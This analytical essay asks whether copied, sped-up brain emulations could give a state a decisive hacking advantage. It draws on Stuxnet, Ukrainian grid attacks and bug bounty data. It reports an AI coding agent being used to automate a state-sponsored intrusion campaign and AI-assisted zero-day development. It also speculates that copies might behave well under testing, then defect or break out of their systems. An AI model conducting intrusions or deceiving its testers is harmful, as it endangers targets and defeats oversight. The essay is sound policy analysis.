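# Emulated hackers: could cyber operations turn a lead in brain emulation into quick advantage?

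## What the claim says and what it assumes

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, faithful enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. Suppose one state, the leading state, had working emulations and its rivals did not. It could run many fast copies of its most skilled people, but it would need a way to turn their work into power before its rivals caught up. The claim is that hacking would be the quickest way. Attacks on software are mostly software, and people develop and test them on computers, so a workforce that runs on computers could prepare them at its own speed. It could then break into the systems that matter most to a rival, including the rival's own emulation program.

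A brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to moving a program onto a new type of computer, which an engineer can do without knowing how the program works as long as she knows its language. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses (the connections between cells). With good models of those units and a record of how they connect in one person's brain, a computer could run that brain.

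An emulation would differ from an employee in three ways that matter to a state that wants a quick advantage. First, the state could copy it. Hanson pointed out that copies need no upbringing or job training, so a copy of a contract lawyer can practise contract law from the moment it starts. Second, the state could run it faster than a living brain, given good enough hardware. The speedup is the number of hours of thinking an emulation does in one hour of ordinary time, so at a speedup of 10 a team gets through a forty-hour week in four hours. Third, the state could save an emulation and restore it later, which provides backups and also lets the state reuse a worker's best condition. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes saving a worker at peak form and starting every short task from that saved copy.

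Shulman also argued that if emulations let an economy double in size every few weeks, a nation whose emulations accepted constant deletion and replacement could quickly gain a preponderance of economic and military power, and that with a large enough lead it might disarm the others. He left the method of disarming open. Hacking is one candidate, and the US Senate has heard a similar argument about advanced AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported testimony by Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that an AI surpassing human abilities might find and exploit flaws well enough to deliver a "splendid first cyber strike". As described, the strike would remove the enemy's ability to reply by cyberattack but would not affect its missiles.

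### The vocabulary, with a hotel

Suppose a hotel chain fits the same electronic lock to every door in all its hotels. The lock has a fault: a card carrying a certain pattern opens any room. The fault is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in a product, or in the way it is set up, that lets people do what the owner did not intend. A card that reliably carries the pattern is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes work. A burglar may know that the lock misreads some cards and still need weeks to make one that opens it.

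A software flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who maintain the software don't know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once they learn of it and issue a repair, called a patch, someone still has to install it on every affected machine. A flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on some machines is an N-day, and the patch gap is the time between the patch becoming visible and its installation on the machines that need it. In an intrusion, an attacker exploits a flaw to break into one machine, then tries to reach administrator credentials and protected data, which usually takes more than one flaw.

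Hacking is easier because the software under attack is for sale. Anyone can buy a copy and practise on it for a year without the target noticing, and a hacker can often set up a thousand practice copies in an afternoon. New weapons hardware allows much less of this. Somebody has to machine the parts of a new missile, assemble it and fire it, then build another if it fails. An emulated engineer running at a speedup of 100 would experience most of that as waiting.

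### Six steps

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following.

1. The leading state can copy skilled labour. One emulated hacker, that is, an emulation of a person skilled at breaking into computer systems, becomes as many as the state's computers can run.
2. Cyber work needs little physical testing, so a workforce that thinks faster also finishes sooner.
3. More labour finds more usable flaws, beyond those that the existing workforce would have found anyway.
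4. Those flaws open a rival's important systems, such as a closed research laboratory, and not only the badly run ones.
5. Access yields a lasting advantage, one that survives the rival's discovery of the intrusion.
6. Defenders cannot respond in time, even with automation of their own.

Different evidence tests different steps. Dated records of real operations show how long preparation takes and what delayed it (step 2). When an AI system searches a widely used program and finds flaws that human reviewers had missed, the result bears on step 3 and little else. Trials on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring attacks, test step 4. Records of what states gained from past intrusions test step 5, and figures on how fast organisations install patches test step 6. Nobody can test step 1 directly. It rests on economic reasoning about emulations and, by analogy,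 on what it costs to run many copies of an AI system.

The first three steps all assume that a shortage of labour holds cyber operations back, and there is decent support for that. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive to play a decisive part, but cyberattacks played a modest one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) thinks this reflects a basic limit of such operations: a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when a commander wants it. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that attackers have struggled to predict what their operations will do, to work across complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important of these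 constraints and expects AI to relieve mainly that one.

Emulation would relieve the same shortage. It might also ease the secrecy problem, since a copy of an officer with clearance already knows what the officer knows. It would help less with predicting effects. An attacker can practise on a copy of a rival's software, but it will rarely have a copy of the rival's whole network, including forgotten machines and local workarounds, and adding staff would not provide one.

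The later steps have less support. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an overall attacker advantage among the standing features of cyber conflict, which supports step 6. (The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or undoing the attack.) But the same paper also lists two features that count against step 5. Cyber capabilities produce low-impact, reversible effects, and cyber conflict moves at network speed only at the tactical level and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives the usual reason for the attacker's edge, that defenders must secure everything while attackers need to succeed only once. This is a good reason to expect some intrusion somewhere, but a weaker reason to expect the particular intrusion that would settle a contest between states.

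A general doubt about quick victories also applies to cyber operations. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers a machine that could work out the easiest route through prepared enemy defences, and observes that even this route would be difficult. The passage is about battlefields, but a well-run network is also a prepared defence.

The argument fails if any one of its six steps fails. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding and the steps were independent, the whole argument would have about a 26 percent chance. But the steps are not independent. Steps 3 and 6, for example, both depend on how many flaws software contains. If the supply is nearly endless, attackers will find plenty and defenders will never fix them all, so both steps hold. If the supply is small, a large attacking workforce will soon run short of flaws and a large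 defending one can fix those that remain, so both steps fail.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

The most advanced work is on flies. In March 2026, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, by the company Eon Systems, described a model of about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, built from the wiring diagram of a real fly's brain and linked to a simulated body. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. Eon Systems acknowledges taking shortcuts: a handful of neurons steer the body, the engineers chose by hand how strongly each one acts on it, and separately trained controllers do the walking. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

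A newer map covers a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By September enthusiasts had connected it to video games, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration admitted that it had learned a single music track and could not play others. More generally, Mineault points out that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out how strong each connection is, how long its signal takes, and the electrical properties of the cells.

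A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), describes the closest attempt so far to simulate one, which Fudan University in China ran in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed (a "speedup" of 1/120, in the argument's terms), so about five minutes of brain time took some ten hours to compute. It did not reproduce a person, and the team had no human wiring diagram, so it guessed the connections from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

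Better maps of the human brain are not close. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which presents a 2026 review article, calls mapping every connection in a human brain far beyond what is technically and economically feasible at present. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital brain" project that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). This imaging records the activity of brain regions, so a model trained on it is not a cell-by-cell copy of anyone's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's goals.

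Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, with an error margin of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. AI may shorten some stages, but Schons doubts that it will shorten all of them, because the work involves handling biological tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. So emulation research, like the missiles, is something that fast thinking alone cannot speed up.

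Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. This may matter more to the hacking argument than the date the models arrive, because a generic brain would lack a hacker's experience. An emulated hacker has to be a copy of a particular hacker, with memories and habits intact, and it has to keep learning, or it won't remember from one day to the next what it finds out about the target. Schons treats copying an individual as a further and more speculative step.

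Slow progress would give rivals some notice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, emulations of simple animals will probably come well before human ones, which leaves time to prepare. A defender that used the time could weaken step 6 before the contest began.

### The hackers that already exist

Hanson's essay considered what would follow if emulation arrived before human-level AI. In hacking, AI has come first. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets around the world. According to ThreatBeat's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving from experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. It also reported what it believed to be the first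 zero-day exploit developed with AI help, which was meant for a campaign of mass break-ins.

A state that gained emulations now would therefore enter a contest that is already automated. Its rivals would have no emulated hackers, but they and the owners of the software under attack would have AI systems that they could copy and run quickly. The leading state's advantage would be only what emulated experts could add to the AI systems that both sides have. That is much smaller than the advantage the argument originally considered, which was that of emulated experts over ordinary human staff.

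These AI systems are also the nearest available evidence of what cheap, copyable, skilled labour can do. They are good evidence on some points, because much of the argument concerns the software under attack and the people who maintain it. The number of flaws in an operating system does not depend on who is searching for them, and neither does the time a hospital takes to install a patch. If extra AI labour keeps finding new flaws in code that people have already searched hard, extra emulated labour probably would too. And if an AI-run attack stalls because someone inside the target must first open a message or connect a machine, an emulated team would stall there too.

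Other results do not carry over, because the two technologies work differently. In an interview with the Allen Institute, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons said that an emulation replicates the architecture that gave rise to a behaviour, while a language model can replicate only the behaviour. So the hourly price and speed of an AI system do not indicate what an emulation would cost or how much faster than a person it would run. An AI system may also lose track of a long operation where an experienced person would not, or succeed because it has absorbed more published code than any person could read. Nor can AI results show whether copies of a person would stay loyal and sane. Hanson thought that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

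AI hackers' successes and failures therefore deserve different weight. The leading state would have AI systems as well as emulations, so its combined workforce could do at least as much as AI hackers can. A failure by AI hackers shows a limit on that workforce only when something about the target caused it, because then a better hacker would have failed too.

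## What a state gains by copying a skilled hacker

A state gains most by copying people it cannot simply hire or train in greater numbers. Hackers who find serious flaws in well-defended products seem to be such people. In 2023 the director of the FBI warned that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all that staff worked only on China. But Benincasa (2024) argues in *From World Champions to State Assets* that this workforce depends on a small group of elite researchers to find flaws.

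*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) counts who submitted reports to the bug bounty programs of Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had at least 19 research teams. One of them, 360 Vulcan, may have had more than 40 members, yet Yuki Chen alone accounted for 68 percent of its reports to Microsoft. When Chen left in 2020 to help found another company, Cyber Kunlun, Qihoo's reports to Microsoft dropped sharply and Cyber Kunlun's climbed. Chen supplied 62 percent of Cyber Kunlun's reports, though some teammates had moved with Chen and were responsible for part of the shift. Zinuo Han's move had a similar effect on Android reports, which fell at Qihoo when Han left and later surged at Han's new employer, the phone maker OPPO.

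Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Vancouver, offers similar evidence. Chinese teams won nearly 80 percent of the prize money in 2017, and then their government barred them from going. In 2022 and 2023, nobody at the contest tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel. Benincasa thinks the absence of Chinese specialists explains this better than any sudden improvement in the phones. Higher private prices may also explain some of it, since a working phone exploit can sell for far more than a contest pays.

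Other bounty programs show the same unevenness. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a security firm's review of a study of Facebook's program and 61 others, reports that the 7 percent of participants with ten or more finds earned 1,622 bounties, 39 percent of the total, while the other 93 percent earned 2,523. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) fitted a formula to the upper end of such data, in which the chance that a researcher has more than *x* finds in a program is proportional to 1/*x*^1.63. By this formula, for every 43 people with more than five finds, about one has more than fifty.

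These counts exaggerate differences in skill because they also reflect time spent. Many participants are hobbyists or users who stumble on a flaw, and Trail of Bits suspects that some of the top accounts belong to teams. The response to higher pay is a better test. In July 2024 Google raised its highest reward from $31,337 to $101,010, and Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the eighteen months before with the six months after. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, because people already in the program turned to harder targets and a few very productive newcomers arrived, some of them perhaps from rival programs. The number of flaws that Google rated high or critical rose by 55 percent, although the average payment for them more than tripled. In the short run, higher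 pay seems mostly to move experts from one target to another. The long-run supply may respond more, since six months is too short to train anyone.

The people who carry out intrusions are also slow to train. In the US military, training takes one to three years and costs $220,000 to $500,000 per person, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. Trainees may not stay long afterwards, since GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated in 2022 that an Army officer might owe only about 1.88 years of service after the course. It is also unclear what the course should contain. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, the cyber conflict researcher says that many of the best hackers learned by playing around as children and at hacker camps, which is hard to turn into a curriculum.

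### One recruit, trained once

Emulation would let a state get around most of this. It would have to find and persuade only one expert, instead of the hundreds it needs today. Some skilled hackers are unwilling to do this work. Qidan He, a star of Pwn2Own, lost his job as head of security at the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo after refusing to carry out attacks for the company, and prominent Chinese hackers publicly supported him. A state may not find five hundred willing experts of that quality, but it can probably find one. It would pay for the training once. A saved emulation also wouldn't leave for the private sector or lose skills it hadn't used for years, as Smeets says human units do.

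The larger gain may be knowledge of a particular target. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets 2022) quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Joyce thinks the key is to know the network better than its owner does. In an ordinary team, only a few people have that knowledge, and each new member has to acquire it again. One emulated hacker could spend three months learning a network, and within hours the state could have fifty emulations who know it equally well.

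Evidence that hackers benefit from sticking to one target is thin. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, studied 14,371 researchers on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for companies. In the early years, researchers filed an average of between two and three reports with each company they dealt with, and by 2021 the average was nearly four. But Wachs attributes much of this rise to trust and better matching between researchers and companies, which would not matter to a spy agency. The top 1 percent in the Trail of Bits figures spread their reports over nearly five programs on average, so the best hackers seem able to take their skill from one target to the next.

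There may also be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks, as the economist Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman. Without merging, if one copy spends a month on a rival's email system and another spends it on the payroll system, they must brief each other, as colleagues do now. To get a hacker who knows both systems first-hand, the state would have to train one copy on both in turn and then duplicate it.

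### Save, copy, delete

Shulman described how an employer could get more out of an emulation than out of an equally able person.

1. Save the emulation's state regularly, and work out at which moment it was most productive.
2. When a short task comes up, start a copy from that moment.
3. Let the copy do the task.
4. Delete it immediately, which frees the computer for a fresh copy and the next task.

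If a task takes longer than the peak lasts, the employer first lets a copy learn what the task requires, then saves that copy as a new file and makes short-lived copies from it. A hacker, for example, could be saved after the copy has spent three months learning the target's network.

Shulman estimated that using copies that always start rested might multiply productivity "severalfold" for any task that takes less than about an hour. He gave no calculation, but working hours alone make the estimate plausible. Someone with a forty-hour week works less than a quarter of its 168 hours. An emulation that kept the same schedule would use computer time even while it slept and relaxed, while copies that always start rested would work nearly all the time. They would therefore do about four times as much work with the same computer time, before any gain from alertness. Shulman expected this to be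 a one-time gain.

Some hacking divides well into such short tasks. A copy that already knows a program can spend forty minutes on one part of the code and write down whatever looks suspicious. When the copy ends, anything it has not written down is lost, including its hunches. Hanson expects much less innovation from a workforce of brief copies of one mind, and this may matter more in hacking than in most trades. Smeets describes hacking as doing the unexpected, and an hour leaves little time to experiment.

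Shulman expected bigger gains from training than from rest. An employer could give thousands of copies of one person different lessons, test them all, keep the copy that did best and start the next round from it. Because the copies start each round identical, a cyber command that does not know how to teach hacking could find out which lessons work without differences between students skewing the results.

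All of these gains depend on the copies accepting deletion. Shulman thought that some people would be willing. Some believe that they survive as long as somebody psychologically continuous with them does, so to them losing an hour is like forgetting the end of a party. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Hanson doubts that the copies need any special devotion, because the original person could agree to the terms before being copied, including when the copies' lives will end. But a copy may feel differently about the agreement when its hour is nearly up. This is a particular problem with hackers, because a copy that changed its mind would be an expert in breaking out of computer systems like the one running it.

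### Loyal copies

Intelligence agencies lose secrets through their own people and systems. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which cost billions of dollars worldwide, both used tools that had leaked from US intelligence. A workforce of copies might leak less. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is then 63 percent. If all 1,000 are copies of one person and would all make the same decision, the chance is 0.1 percent. For real copies, it would be somewhere in between because their experiences would differ, but replacing them every hour would leave little time for them to diverge.

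The state could also test copies far more thoroughly than it can test employees. Shulman mentions psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. A tester could offer the same saved person a thousand staged bribes, and the person would remember none of the earlier offers. The tests could still miss a patient traitor, because an emulation that can never be sure a situation is real might behave well until it finds an opportunity that it thinks no tester could have staged.

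Such a traitor would be much more dangerous as an emulation than as an employee. If the original is secretly disloyal, so is every copy, and all of them may act on it in the same week. A rival who altered the saved file could also compromise every copy made from it. Copies of an honest original still share its blind spots, which limits what extra copies can find. A state could reduce the danger by copying several people and having them check one another's work, but it would then have more originals to vet, and a single leaker among them could still give a secret away.

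### What a cyber force needs besides hackers

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015) records an optimistic view of how copying could help an organisation. Eckersley, then chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested that copies would need less management because they would share a goal. An emulation with 1,000 times the resources might then have 1,000 times the capacity.

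Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* gives reasons to expect a smaller gain. More than forty states have publicly set up military cyber commands, but few conduct many operations. Smeets explains this by listing five things a cyber force needs, of which hackers are only a part.

| What the force needs | Examples | What copying supplies |
|---|---|---|
| People | Bug hunters, operators, testers, lawyers, linguists, strategists, agents on site | Every desk job for which the state has emulated somebody, but no agents on site |
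| Exploits | Methods for using unknown and known flaws | The labour to develop them |
| Tools | Software for controlling machines and stealing or wiping data | The labour to write and maintain it |
| Infrastructure | Servers, web domains, databases of targets, a cyber range | Staff to run it, but no hardware and no data about targets |
| Organisation | A legal mandate, links to intelligence agencies, approval of operations | Fewer handovers between staff, but no mandate |

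Smeets considers people the most important of the five and zero-days perhaps the least, which favours the argument for copying. But most people in cyber operations are not elite hackers. According to GAO, the US Department of Defense has about 61,000 staff and 9,500 contractors in cyberspace operations, spread over about 440 organisations, and many of these people work on defence. Hackers also differ in their skills. Benincasa found that in China, elite researchers find flaws and a separate group of contractors carries out the intrusions.

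A state that can emulate a hacker can also emulate a lawyer, a linguist and an engineer who understands power grids. This is a fair answer to Smeets, but it means the leading state has to scan perhaps a hundred willing people from different trades, and their emulations have to work together. Hanson notes that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

A state that copied a skilled hacker would still need agents on site for some operations, and hardware for training. When the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet malware, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped them collect information on site. Cyber ranges, where operators train, cost a few million dollars each in many European countries, while the US Army is investing about a billion in one. Smeets thinks that operators who train on the larger kind reach a different level of skill.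 The cost would hardly stop a state that can afford brain emulation, but the hardware would still take as long as usual to build, however fast the emulated hackers think.

Copying would help units that lack real experience. Smeets says that some NATO commands have units that have never carried out a real attack and can practise only on ranges, partly because the law forbids them to operate in peacetime. Copies of a single operator with years of real intrusions at an intelligence agency could fill such a unit, though it would still need permission to act.

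### Emulated hackers or AI hackers

Even if copying works as Shulman described, a state might get the same labour more cheaply from AI built for the purpose. An emulation has to include the parts of the brain that handle balance, hunger and sight, which contribute little to hacking. If a human brain has 170 trillion connections and a simulation stores ten bytes for each, it would fill the memory of about 21,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. If those chips could also do the calculations in real time, and each rented for $2 an hour, one emulated hacker would cost about $42,000 an hour. Twelve hours' rent would pay for the most expensive training of a US operator. The same hardware could run about 1,300 copies of an AI model that needs 16 such chips.

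The true cost could easily be higher. At the same rent, an hour of brain time on the much slower Fudan simulation would cost about $3.4 million. Chips will get cheaper before anyone has an emulation to run, but that will make AI cheaper too. Engineers might shrink the emulation by leaving out biological detail, but the more they leave out, the more it resembles an AI trained to imitate a hacker, and the less certain they can be that it has kept the hacker's skill.

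The best reply is that price per hour is a poor measure of a rare skill's value. Cheap AI hackers are no help if they cannot find a way into a system. According to Trail of Bits, an exploitable zero-day can sell for up to millions of dollars to the right buyer. For $2 million, a state could run an emulated Yuki Chen for about 48 hours. It could use a handful of such experts to choose targets and judge results while AI systems did most of the work.

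Copying a skilled hacker is useful only if AI still lacks expert judgement when emulations arrive. Schons's optimistic guess is that they will arrive in the late 2040s, and attackers already appear to have a zero-day exploit that AI helped to develop. Smeets, whose book explains why states struggle to build cyber forces, expects that AI able to do a mid-level engineer's job could also write malware for states at a scale impossible today, provided they have the data and the means to test it. Once AI can do that, it seems unlikely to lack expert judgement for another twenty years.

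Trust may be a more durable reason to prefer emulations. A government can have decades of evidence about a senior officer's conduct, but none about a new AI system's. That evidence applies to an emulation only if the copy is very exact. Drugs and lack of sleep change a person's judgement through small changes in brain chemistry, and small errors in a brain model might similarly alter the judgement of every copy. The state would therefore have to test the emulation from scratch, as it would an AI.

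## Why cyber operations can be prepared quickly, and what still takes time

A state's workforce of copied people or AI systems will finish early only if the work can be done at the workers' speed, and much of hacking can. Someone looking for a flaw in a program runs a copy of it, gives it an unusual input and often sees within seconds whether anything went wrong. If the attempt fails, the hacker loses almost nothing and can restore the copy to its earlier state and try again. A chemist with an idea for a drug may wait years for an equally clear answer.

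Similarly, Paul Scharre of CNAS told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI faster than other kinds of warfare, because logistics do not hold it back and it already moves at machine speed. Those reasons apply to the computers, but most operations also depend on people, and some on heavy machinery.

An attacker can get an exact copy only of software that is available to everyone. Anyone can install Windows 10, for example, which has about 50 million lines of code (Schneier 2021, *The Coming AI Hackers*). An exploit that works on the attacker's copy will usually work on a rival's machine with the same version and settings. An attacker can also buy most of the parts of a ministry's network, but has to find out how they fit together.

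In the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, which Schneier attributes to the Chinese military, the hackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a public software package. They could have practised that step at home for as long as they liked. But then they had to find their way around Equifax's own network, where they found usernames and passwords that opened further systems. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people. Attackers can make later steps easier to rehearse by copying configuration files and rebuilding part of the network at home, but somebody has to explore the real network first.

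### Thinking and waiting

Suppose an operation needs *c* hours of thinking, such as reading code and writing exploits, and *w* hours of waiting for things that do not go faster when the hackers do. At a speedup of *k*, the thinking takes *c*/*k* hours and the waiting still takes *w*, so the whole operation takes

*c*/*k* + *w* hours.

Suppose an operation takes ordinary hackers 1,000 hours, of which 900 are thinking and 100 are waiting. Emulated hackers running 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in 0.9 hours but still wait 100, so the operation would take about 101 hours and be only about ten times faster. Most of that gain comes early, since a speedup of 10 already cuts the time to 190 hours and a speedup of 100 cuts it to 109. No speedup can bring it below 100. In computing, this limit on how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster is called Amdahl's law.

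The share of time spent waiting therefore matters more than the exact speedup. If 10 of the 1,000 hours were spent waiting, the same thousandfold speedup would make the operation about 91 times faster, but if 500 were, the operation would be only about twice as fast.

The formula is too pessimistic because it treats the amount of waiting as fixed. Hackers can sometimes avoid a slow test by reading the code closely enough to predict the result. Ordinary hackers would not think for two hundred hours to avoid a one-hour wait, but emulated hackers running 1,000 times faster would save time by doing so, because the two hundred hours would take them twelve minutes. A state with many computers can also run tests in parallel. Both methods work well on software but badly on people and machinery.

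### Where the waiting comes from

Speeding up an emulated hacker does not speed up the program it attacks. Suppose a hacker thinks for ten minutes before each attempt, and the attempt takes ten seconds to run. An ordinary hacker makes about six attempts an hour. At a speedup of 1,000, the thinking takes 0.6 seconds but the run still takes ten, so the emulation makes about 340 attempts an hour, or 58 times as many. To get closer to 1,000 times as many, it would have to run several attempts at once, which it can do only if they don't depend on one another's results.

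Network delay would feel long to an emulation but add little time to the operation. A command sent to a rival's distant server might take 0.1 seconds to get a reply, which would feel like 100 seconds to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human. Even 10,000 such exchanges, one after another, would take less than 17 minutes of ordinary time. The state could pause the emulation between replies, or run it more slowly during this work, to use less computing power.

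People cause longer waits. An employee who leaves work at six on Friday and returns at nine on Monday is away for 63 hours, or just over seven years to an emulation at that speed. Emulations can write a more convincing email and send it to more people, but somebody still has to open it. Maintenance schedules can cause even longer delays. If a machine has no outside connection and receives new files only when a technician visits every six weeks, an attacker who misses one visit has to wait for the next.

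Attackers also go slowly on purpose. If a network's normal traffic can hide 20 gigabytes a night, stealing 2,000 gigabytes without attracting attention takes a hundred nights. A state in a hurry might not wait. Healey (2022) argues that cyber operations have looked so limited partly because states have not been willing to risk more for larger gains. A leading state that expected to win within a month could take everything in one night and accept being discovered. It would then lose the chance to stay in the network, so it would have to get what it needed the first time.

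### How long real operations took

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer measured how long five operations against Ukraine took from the start of development to the effect. Investigators attribute these operations to Russian-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | Computers failed for up to 20 hours; staff restored them before election day |
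| Power grid, 2015 | 19 | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 | The attack partly worked; operators reversed it within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 | The malware destroyed data on a very large scale, including outside the intended targets |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 | A small disruption, with the spread under control |

Maschmeyer sees a trade-off between an operation's speed, the intensity of its effects, and the attacker's control over them, so improving one tends to weaken the others. The hackers who rushed to disrupt the 2014 election, for instance, overlooked the commission's backups. Emulations would loosen this trade-off because they could do more checking in the same number of days, but they would not remove it. The more machines an attacker infects, the more likely an owner is to notice, however carefully the attacker has planned.

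The two attacks on the power grid took longest to prepare. NotPetya, which did by far the most harm, hit ordinary computers and took six months. A leaked US tool also shortened its preparation, and the six months do not include the work that went into that tool.

In the 2015 attack, the hackers took five months to get from the power companies' office computers to the control systems, then another fourteen to learn how to operate a power plant. These are calendar times, and nobody has published how much of each the hackers spent thinking and how much they spent waiting. If the fourteen months were all thinking and the five were all waiting, thinking 1,000 times faster would cut the operation from nineteen months to about five. If half of the learning consisted of waiting to see what the plant's engineers did, it would take about twelve. The gain is less than fourfold either way, though the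 five months surely included some thinking too.

Sandworm, the group behind the 2015 attack, seems to have learned faster with experience. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reports that in late 2022 the group probably tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation by using software already installed there. The hackers had entered the network by June, and the power failed on October 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*. Mandiant, the security firm that responded, thinks the industrial part of the attack may have taken as little as two months to develop, according to Industrial News' *Sandworm unveiled as October 2022 Ukraine infrastructure hackers*. Mandiant also thinks the group could quickly do the same to other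 manufacturers' equipment. This supports the case for emulation, because if a state saved an emulation after its first attack on a power grid, every later copy would start with that experience.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, is the main case in which practising on copies of software was not enough. The centrifuges, at an enrichment plant in Natanz, spun uranium gas to concentrate the form that reactors and bombs need. According to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to supporting an Israeli air strike or relying on negotiations, and his administration planned the operation over several years. Maschmeyer puts the development time at five years.

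Siemens sold the plant's models of industrial controller to other customers too, so the attackers could test their code on controllers of their own. But they also needed to know how the rotors in Iran's centrifuges would respond to stress, which they could not learn from a controller. The centrifuges were an obsolete and unreliable design from around 1970. The New York Times reported that Israel had spun virtually identical ones at its Dimona nuclear complex and spent two years testing the worm there.

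Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* (2013) reconstructs two quite different attacks from the code. One raised the gas pressure, and an early sample of it turned up on a virus-scanning website in 2007. The code took over controllers that could each manage up to 984 centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room saw nothing unusual while it closed valves to let gas into the centrifuges but not out. It also monitored the centrifuges closely, apparently so that it could stop before they broke in large numbers. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early and leave the engineers puzzled.

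Such an attack required very detailed knowledge of the plant, as Langner points out. A small change in the plant's configuration could also make the attack useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in each group. An emulated hacker might rewrite the code for a new layout in seconds, but somebody would first have to find out about the change, at a plant with no connection to the internet.

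Much of the necessary knowledge may not have been on any computer. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton notes that engineers often pass on the details of running an industrial plant by word of mouth. A spy on site can learn them, but this is expensive, risky and limited to the pace of an ordinary job, as it was for the Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic.

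Delivery was slow for the same reason. Someone had to carry the pressure attack into the plant, probably on an engineer's portable computer or a USB stick. In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler attack on the rotors' speed that could copy itself across trusted networks and USB sticks. Langner suspects that they had lost their direct way in. The new version used four zero-days, according to Abu-Nimeh (2011). A large staff of emulated hackers could have supplied these more easily than any other part of Stuxnet. The zero-days gave access to Windows computers, but somebody still had to carry the infected device into the plant. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes Langner's view that almost every large industrial or military site depends on contractors, many of whom are good engineers but bad at security. An attacker can usually find such a contractor, but then has to wait for the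 contractor's next visit to the site.

Even after delivery, the speed attack ran only about once a month. It first drove the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. A month later it slowed them to 120 and sped them up again, taking them through the speeds at which they shake most. The attackers could have worked faster if they had cared less about secrecy. Langner, in the passage Schneier quotes, attributes much of Stuxnet's cost to limits the attackers set themselves, including the need to pass off damage as unreliability. But he doubts that smashing everything would have achieved more. Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in summer 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock.

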